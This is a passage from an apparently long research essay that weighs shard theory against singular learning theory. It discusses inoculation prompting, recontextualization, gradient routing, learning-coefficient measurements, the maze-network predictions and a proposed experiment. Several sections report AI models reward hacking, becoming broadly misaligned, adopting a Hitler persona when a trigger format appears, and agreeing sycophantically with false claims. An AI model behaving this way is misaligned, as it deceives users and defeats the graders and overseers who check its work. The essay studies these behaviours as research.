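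Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt's effect depends on how strongly it brings out the trait before training. If it brings out more of the trait than the training answers contain, training can make the model show less of the trait than before. A member of that project later revised the explanation for the method, in a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*. The original idea was that the prompt keeps the model obedient by making the instructions match the behaviour. The revised idea is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a bad persona.

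The two-weight network from the discussion of training order can represent this. Let w₁ respond to the question and w₂ to the prompt, and let the output w₁ + w₂ be the strength of the trait. The training answers show the trait at strength 1. When the prompt is present, gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each closes half of any gap between the model's output and the training answers. At test time the prompt is absent, so the output is w₁ alone.

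| Prompt during training | Trait from the prompt before training | Trait without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks for the trait, partly effective | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Asks for the trait, fully effective | 1 | 0 |
| Brings out more than the answers show | 1.5 | −0.25 |

This toy model also implies that an irrelevant prompt should limit the spread of a trait if the prompt is always the same, and that varying its wording should weaken this effect. With ten partly effective prompts, each with its own weight, w₁ changes on every example but each prompt's weight changes on only one in ten. The trait's strength without a prompt is then 0.45, instead of 0.25 after training with a single prompt.

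Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested both effects across seven setups. Some irrelevant prompts suppressed traits. In the medical task, for example, a chess-player persona partly suppressed emergent misalignment. But in the Spanish task, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread further. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt usually made it less effective, and removed the benefit entirely with insecure code. Riché and Warncke used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and only one random seed for each result. They conclude that part of the reported benefit of inoculation comes from testing the model under a different prompt, though they can't say how large that part is.

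These results count against the idea that models simply learn the simplest rule that fits the data. If every training example includes the same prompt, "always show the trait" and "show it when the prompt is present" fit equally well. Most people would call the unconditional rule simpler, yet the models often learned something closer to the conditional one. The free energy formula does not explain the preference in the two-weight network either, because all the perfect solutions again have the same LLC.

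Shard theory explains this more easily because, on this theory, training strengthens whatever computations were active, and those that responded to the prompt were active throughout. However, the calculation in the table needs only gradient descent and two weights, so it can be done without shard theory.

### Prompts with the opposite meaning

A prompt can bring back a trained behaviour without meaning the same thing as the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, together with 3,000 harmless examples. Given that format, models trained without an added prompt said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to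 almost 100%. The rate was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite.

Models trained identically except for the random seed also differed. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A different training prompt had much more predictable effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar pattern with an invented word. Prompts that negated the word, or replaced it with English synonyms, often still brought out the misaligned behaviour, but the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

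For shard theory, this means that similarity of meaning is the wrong measure for at least some cues, because shared words can matter more. Shard theory can accommodate this, since any input can count as context, but only after someone has found out which inputs matter. The differences between seeds are a problem for predicting outcomes with either theory, and they are also examples of path dependence.

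More recent work has confirmed the basic effect and found some limits. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models of 6.9 billion weights, two of which had received alignment pretraining. The prompt worked better than placebo prompts, and unlike in the Hitler experiment, some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation was less successful with models that agree with a user's false claim. These models need to learn to give the right answer as well as to stop agreeing, and inoculation rarely taught them to do that.

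### Changing the prompt in reinforcement learning

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that were trained with rewards in a realistic process and learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were graded, which is called reward hacking. According to Dubiński and colleagues, these models became misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

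Shard theory suggests that training in conversation should affect behavior most in conversation, and this is one of the better matches between the theory and a realistic system. But singular learning theory can also explain this pattern. The hacking episodes and the safety training together provide evidence for a model that behaves differently in the two settings, so a conditional solution may fit them better than a general one.

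Inoculation prompting reduced the emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The prompt was present both when the model produced its attempts and when it learned from them. Adding a permissive prompt to finished episodes, then training a model on them as examples, did not prevent the misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation worked better at Anthropic than in their own experiments partly because the models there were trained on their own answers. They tested this by training models to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. This fits the two-weight network, where a model that already gives the trained answer under the prompt has little left to learn. But one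 of the other models they tried showed no such benefit. Including the reasoning behind the answers also seemed to help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, its rate of misaligned answers was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed.

Recontextualization, which Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and others introduced in 2025, trains a model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers as though it had given them under a prompt that permits it. Tan and colleagues cite the method as an effective way to reduce specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose. They also cite a related case study by Azarbal and others in which removing the explanatory context from the training data made reward hacking more frequent.

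In the two-weight network, suppose that permission raises the bad trait to 0.5 and the training answers contain none of it. Training then lowers each weight by 0.25. The trait falls to 0 with permission and to −0.25 without it, so training on the prompt with permission also changes behavior without permission. This calculation again depends only on gradient descent, and Turner's part in the work is not evidence that shard theory predicted the result.

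MacDiarmid and his colleagues propose that inoculation interrupts an association between cheating and misalignment that the model learned in pretraining. Dubiński and colleagues add that the method should work less well when the association is stronger. They point out that restoring the training prompt had the greatest effect for the Hitler persona, less for insecure code and least for false trivia answers, though these experiments also differed in other ways.

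If such associations exist before fine-tuning, researchers might be able to measure them in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions on the training and test questions. Comparing internal activity could provide the measure of similarity that shard theory lacks, but only if it also works for training tasks that weren't used to develop the measure. Soligo has noted that whether a behaviour has spread "broadly" depends on how one divides domains. She and her colleagues divided them by subject, which may not match the divisions within a network.

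## What each theory has predicted, and what could refute it

Shard theorists and singular learning theorists can both explain why a model trained on insecure code misbehaves on other tasks, but their explanations came after the result. A prediction is better evidence for a theory if someone recorded it beforehand, it was precise enough to be wrong, and its failure would have counted against the theory.

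### The maze team's recorded predictions

While studying the maze-solving network, the members of Turner's team each wrote down their predictions. Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, published the questions in 2023 in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The first experiments were finished by then, but readers had not seen the results and could still make their own predictions. Turner promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive. He left the team's answers for a later retrospective, so we can score only the readers' answers and a few predictions that the team described elsewhere.

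Before the project began, Turner proposed one behavioural test. In training, when the mouse clearly moved towards cheese, the cheese was nearly always close by. If past rewards make the mouse respond to similar situations, cheese that is close in a straight line should attract it even when the walk is no shorter. The absence of this effect would have counted against shard theory.

The team's first analysis seemed to confirm the effect of straight-line distance, but a later analysis by Grietzer and Turner found weak support for it. Straight-line distance and walking distance from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Removing straight-line distance from the statistical model reduced its accuracy only slightly in the first 10,000 runs and not at all in a second 10,000. Turner would no longer have made the effect a headline result.

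Even a strong effect of straight-line distance would not have distinguished shard theory from other explanations. One reader, who had already heard a little about the results, also predicted that this distance would matter, but based the prediction on what a convolutional network learns easily. Such a network passes information between neighbouring parts of the picture, so nearby cheese might have more influence whatever the history of reward. The test therefore doesn't show what shard theory predicts beyond the fact that a neural network responds to context, which is what Roger had asked.

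The other predictions that allow some kind of score are these:

| Prediction | Probability given beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse is likelier to choose cheese when the decision square is near the top-right block | None published; the team reported its expectation afterwards | The first analysis found the opposite, and the later one treated it as a statistical artefact |
| An edit can cut cheese-seeking by 90% without cutting corner-seeking by more than a quarter | 50–70% from readers | Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of the move towards cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 |
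| Changing 0.01% of the network's activity can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 1–40% from readers | Changing a single number often worked, but one of the first three random mazes the team showed resisted |
| The network has several goals that depend on context | 15–60% from readers | The team concluded that it does |

The second result only approximately matches its question, because the result concerns a single move and the question was about reaching the cheese. Still, the editing experiments went better than many readers expected.

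The last row matters most for shard theory and is the hardest to score. Readers also gave the network anywhere from a 0.5% to an 80% chance of having a single objective. That range is fair evidence against the critics who told Turner that everyone already believed in shards. But the question did not specify a measurement that would settle whether the network had a single objective. A related question asked how likely the team was to *conclude* that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. Most readers who answered chose a figure between 60% and 85%, but one wrote "conclude what you want".

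Another reader asked whether the team had written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Without that, a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumption. In the first row of the table, for example, the team had reasoned that a decision square far from the corner was less like the situations where the mouse had found cheese. When the effect came out reversed, the team lost confidence in the statistic and kept the theory. It was probably right about the statistic, since this distance alone predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". For the same reason, a result in the expected direction should not have counted for much either.

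Peli and Alex suggested a rival account in which the mouse gets some value on each turn from being near the corner, gets a fixed value from cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the game. Under these assumptions, a single utility function might produce both of the strongest effects. They doubted that it would fit the numbers, but left the test for later. They also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. A fixed utility function over cheese and corner could not easily explain such changes, so finding stable priorities would count against shards.

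A reader of the same analysis proposed a riskier test: training DreamerV3 on the task. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its world along with a policy. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised if it reached the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and very surprised if it did so in more than 99%. The reader then offered to bet at even odds that it would exceed 90%. The test could prove Turner's expectations wrong, but he had also said that the result would make little difference to shard theory as applied to language models.

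The same reader asked what would happen if the cheese appeared in both right-hand corners during training. Turner guessed that a mouse that missed the cheese would end up far to the right, either high or low. He did not know whether it would have one shard for going right, two for the separate corners, or something else. A theory of how rewards build values should eventually let us predict which, and the experiment would take few resources.

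Turner made his best recorded prediction after the cheese vector worked, when he gave a 60% chance that similar arithmetic on a language model's internal activity could quickly remove or modify its values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze network and later raised it to 65%. Researchers have since steered language models in this way, and Turner counts the prediction as a success. However, steering requires only that the network represent a trait in a way outsiders can find and change, so it could work equally well on a network with one goal.

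### Building separate parts on purpose

If separable influences don't form by themselves, or form where nobody can find them, a designer might put them in chosen places. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, present a method for doing this, with Turner as the last author. Ordinary training sends a correction from the loss back to every weight that contributed to the output. Gradient routing blocks part of that correction, depending on the example. At a chosen point in the network, the method replaces the activity *a* with

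m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where the mask m is usually 0 or 1, and stop(a) equals *a* but lets no correction through. The network's output is the same either way. With m = 0, though, the example cannot change the earlier weights by this route.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second decoder that saw only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but drew nearly the same image for all the others. In a language model with 303 million weights, they routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal activity. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

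In the experiment closest to shard theory, an agent learned through reinforcement learning to go to two kinds of square, Diamond and Ghost, and the researchers routed the two behaviours to separate modules. Removing the Ghost module steered the agent towards Diamond. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had the labels that routing needs.

The results show that one policy can contain two removable influences, which is what shard theorists believe about trained agents in general. But the researchers imposed the separation themselves, so they did not test whether reward alone would have produced it, and a failure could have meant only that the masks were in the wrong place. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the method, Turner (2024) gave a practical motive for it. A model trained to help with research may also learn to model human psychology, and developers might want its help without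 having it reason about how to manipulate them. Gradient routing is better described as inspired by the same interests as shard theory than as a test of it. Any successor that imposes the separation by design would also fail to test whether reward alone produces it.

Cloud and colleagues also reported a more relevant by-product, which they call absorption. Routing a narrow set of examples drew in related material that they had not routed. After training, the dimension for "California" was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This resembles the lesson-order example, where the first lesson trained one weight and left nothing for the second lesson to change. A shard theorist would similarly expect reward to strengthen a computation that already works before it builds a new one. One could test this by training an agent without masks on a single behaviour, adding related behaviours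 later, and checking whether removing the original computation also disables the later behaviours.

### Stages of learning in small transformers

Singular learning theory has a stronger record of measurement, though not all of the measurements tested predictions. Hoogland and his colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training in two small transformers, the type of network used for language models. One predicted text and the other solved regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages according to how the LLC was changing, then looked for changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. The stages matched these changes well. In the text model, for example, they followed its progress from learning pairs of words to learning longer phrases and then forming the circuit that continues repeated sequences.

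A poor match would have counted against the idea that geometry reflects internal structure. But the theory did not predict how many stages there would be, when they would begin, or what the network would learn in each. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is similarly hard to refute.

Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input, using a moderate number of different rules. The networks first adopted a general method that also works for new rules, then came to rely on the particular rules in the training data. Researchers had already seen this reversal, so singular learning theory explained it only after the fact, but part of the explanation could be tested. If the memorising solution is more accurate on the training data but more complex, the posterior should favour the general solution at first and the memorising one later. The LLC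 estimates supported this explanation. If the memorising solution had been simpler, the trade-off between accuracy and complexity could not have explained why it came second.

This also means more data of the same kind can make a network generalise worse. The opposite happened in Elliott's grid, where it was the later policy that found cheese everywhere.

Singular learning theory's most precise successful prediction so far is the pentagon-to-hexagon transition in the toy network. However, that prediction was about the Bayesian posterior, and SGD did not follow it.

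### Choosing data to produce a structure

*Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, reports a more demanding kind of test. Instead of explaining what a network has learned, they try to choose data that will make it learn something specific. Their main tool is the susceptibility, which measures how much some property of the network responds to a small change in the data:

χ = (1 / nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩ / ∂h, at h = 0.

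Here φ is a measurement on the weights and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the posterior. The shift in the data towards a chosen kind of example is h, the number of samples is n, and β controls how strongly the posterior depends on the loss. To study one component of a network, Wang and Murfet let φ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. A positive χ means that more examples of the chosen kind would make the loss more sensitive to changes in the component.

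Researchers can estimate the susceptibility χ without retraining the network. It equals minus the covariance between φ and the example's loss (relative to the average loss), which they can calculate from slightly disturbed copies of the trained weights. Given the susceptibilities for many components and examples, they can solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce the change they want in the network.

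#### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". They used the design of Hoogland's text model, which has 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that draw on earlier words. They used the susceptibilities to identify a set of tokens that affected the circuit most, many of them in repeated phrases. They then trained new models, multiplying those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four random seeds for each setting.

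The results went in the predicted direction. With a weight of 0, the circuit hardly formed, and the susceptibilities for repeated phrases were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier and more strongly. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Wang and Murfet predicted only the direction of the effect, though no effect or the reverse effect would have counted against them. The same prediction could also be made without singular learning theory, because a model that gets no credit for continuing repeated phrases is unlikely to learn how. A better test would compare tokens chosen by susceptibility with tokens that a person had picked out as repetitions. The intervention also had side effects, changing how the blocked models responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

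#### Choosing between two algorithms

Their second experiment is harder to explain by common sense. Transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets of each kind. The omitted sequences reveal which rule it learned, since only a network that counts accepts them.

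Both rules have zero training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured which training examples affected the LLC of each solution and found two useful types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal counts but spend more of their length with too many brackets closed. Both rules reject both types, so neither type directly distinguishes between the rules. Wang and Murfet then added each type to the data and trained 100 new models on each version.

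| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Up for nesting | Up for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Up for counting | Down for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

On the original data, models tend to score near 0 or near 1, so the mean score is roughly the share of models that learned nesting. That share fell from about a third to zero with one change to the data and rose to about half with the other.

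Wang and Murfet got both outcomes they wanted, but the second came about for a reason they had not predicted. They meant to make counting more complex but instead made nesting simpler. *Patterning* suggests that the change in data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes. This may be right, but it also shows how a prediction about the LLC can fail without weakening the theory much.

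The original split between the two rules is another problem for the idea that SGD samples from the posterior. Nesting's 31% share corresponds to log-odds of about −0.8. With equal losses, the main term of the posterior log-odds is the difference in LLC multiplied by log n. If there were 100,000 training samples, log n would be 11.5, and the two LLCs would have to differ by only 0.07. A difference of 1 would leave about one model in 100,000 with the more complex rule. Smaller terms in the formula could alter these figures, but a split this even would be a remarkable coincidence if the posterior alone determined the outcome. It is easier to explain if the random start often determines which rule a network reaches, and the LLC only shifts the odds.

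Another explanation relies less on the posterior. A half-trained network that is starting to check nesting will make mistakes on sequences that are almost nested. Adding more of those sequences raises its loss and could push it towards counting. The two explanations overlap, because the LLC depends on the loss of slightly imperfect networks. But SGD could respond to such mistakes without approximating the posterior.

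Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior is a hypothesis, and they count their results as further evidence for it. If the experiments had failed, they could have blamed that link or a poor estimate of the LLC without rejecting Watanabe's theorems. Their results concern circuits and algorithms in small models, not values, and they say that how their measurements relate to safety-relevant behaviour needs more study.

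### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A maze experiment, proposed here, could test the theories on something closer to a value. It uses Elliott's open grid and two blocks of recorded episodes. The cheese is always in the top-left corner in the corner block and can be anywhere in the scattered block. All the episodes come from a fixed exploring policy that moves towards the cheese half the time and at random otherwise.

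One group of mice trains on the corner block and then the scattered block. A second group starts with the same weights and gets the same episodes, but with the blocks reversed. A third group gets all the episodes shuffled together. Each update makes the recorded actions more probable in proportion to the episode's return. Because the mice do not choose these episodes, the total loss is the same for every group, and an ideal Bayesian learner would ignore the order.

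After both blocks, the experimenters test each mouse with the cheese and the corner equally far away in opposite directions, and record how likely it is to move towards the cheese. They also test it without cheese to see whether it still tends to move towards the corner. They estimate the LLC on the data the mouse last trained on, since the estimate makes little sense where training has not settled. All the mice then train on the same shuffled mixture and take the tests again. In a second version of the experiment, the mice collect their own episodes from the same mazes.

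The reversed order is the most informative. A mouse that learned to find scattered cheese already does well when the corner block begins. From then on, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same return. If corner-seeking has the lower LLC on those episodes, noisy training could gradually shift the mouse towards corner-seeking. A shard theorist could instead expect cheese-seeking to persist, because it is active whenever the reward arrives.

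| Proposed measurement | Ideal Bayesian learner | SGD that drifts towards a lower LLC | Shards that form early and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both blocks, recorded episodes | Order makes no difference | Corner pull is stronger when the corner block came last, and the LLC falls during that block | Corner pull is stronger when the corner block came first |
| After mixed training, recorded episodes | Order makes no difference | Preferences and LLCs become the same | The difference shrinks but may remain when there is no cheese |
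| After mixed training, mice choose their own episodes | Any difference comes from the episodes they collected | Differences fade as the mice gather similar experience | The difference is larger than with recorded episodes and fades more slowly |

These entries are inferences from the two theories, and their proponents might not accept them. Pope, for example, denies that deep learning depends much on training order, so he might reject the whole last column. If he does, he should say so before the experiment. A finding of no difference would then count against anyone who holds that early values usually last, but not against him.

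A difference after the first two blocks would show that SGD does not behave like a Bayesian learner with access to all the episodes, which few people would dispute. The drift is a more serious test of singular learning theory. If mice trained for a long time on the corner block moved steadily towards a policy with equal loss and a higher LLC, the theory would be poor at predicting what SGD favours. The experimenters should first check the LLC estimates on the shuffled mice, so that nobody can blame the estimates afterwards. The LLC should rise as those mice go from wandering to finding cheese, as it did in Elliott's experiment. If it does not, the experimenters should discard the LLC results before comparing the two orders.

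They should also decide in advance how large a difference counts. If mouse preferences within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 25 mice per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points between the two orders.
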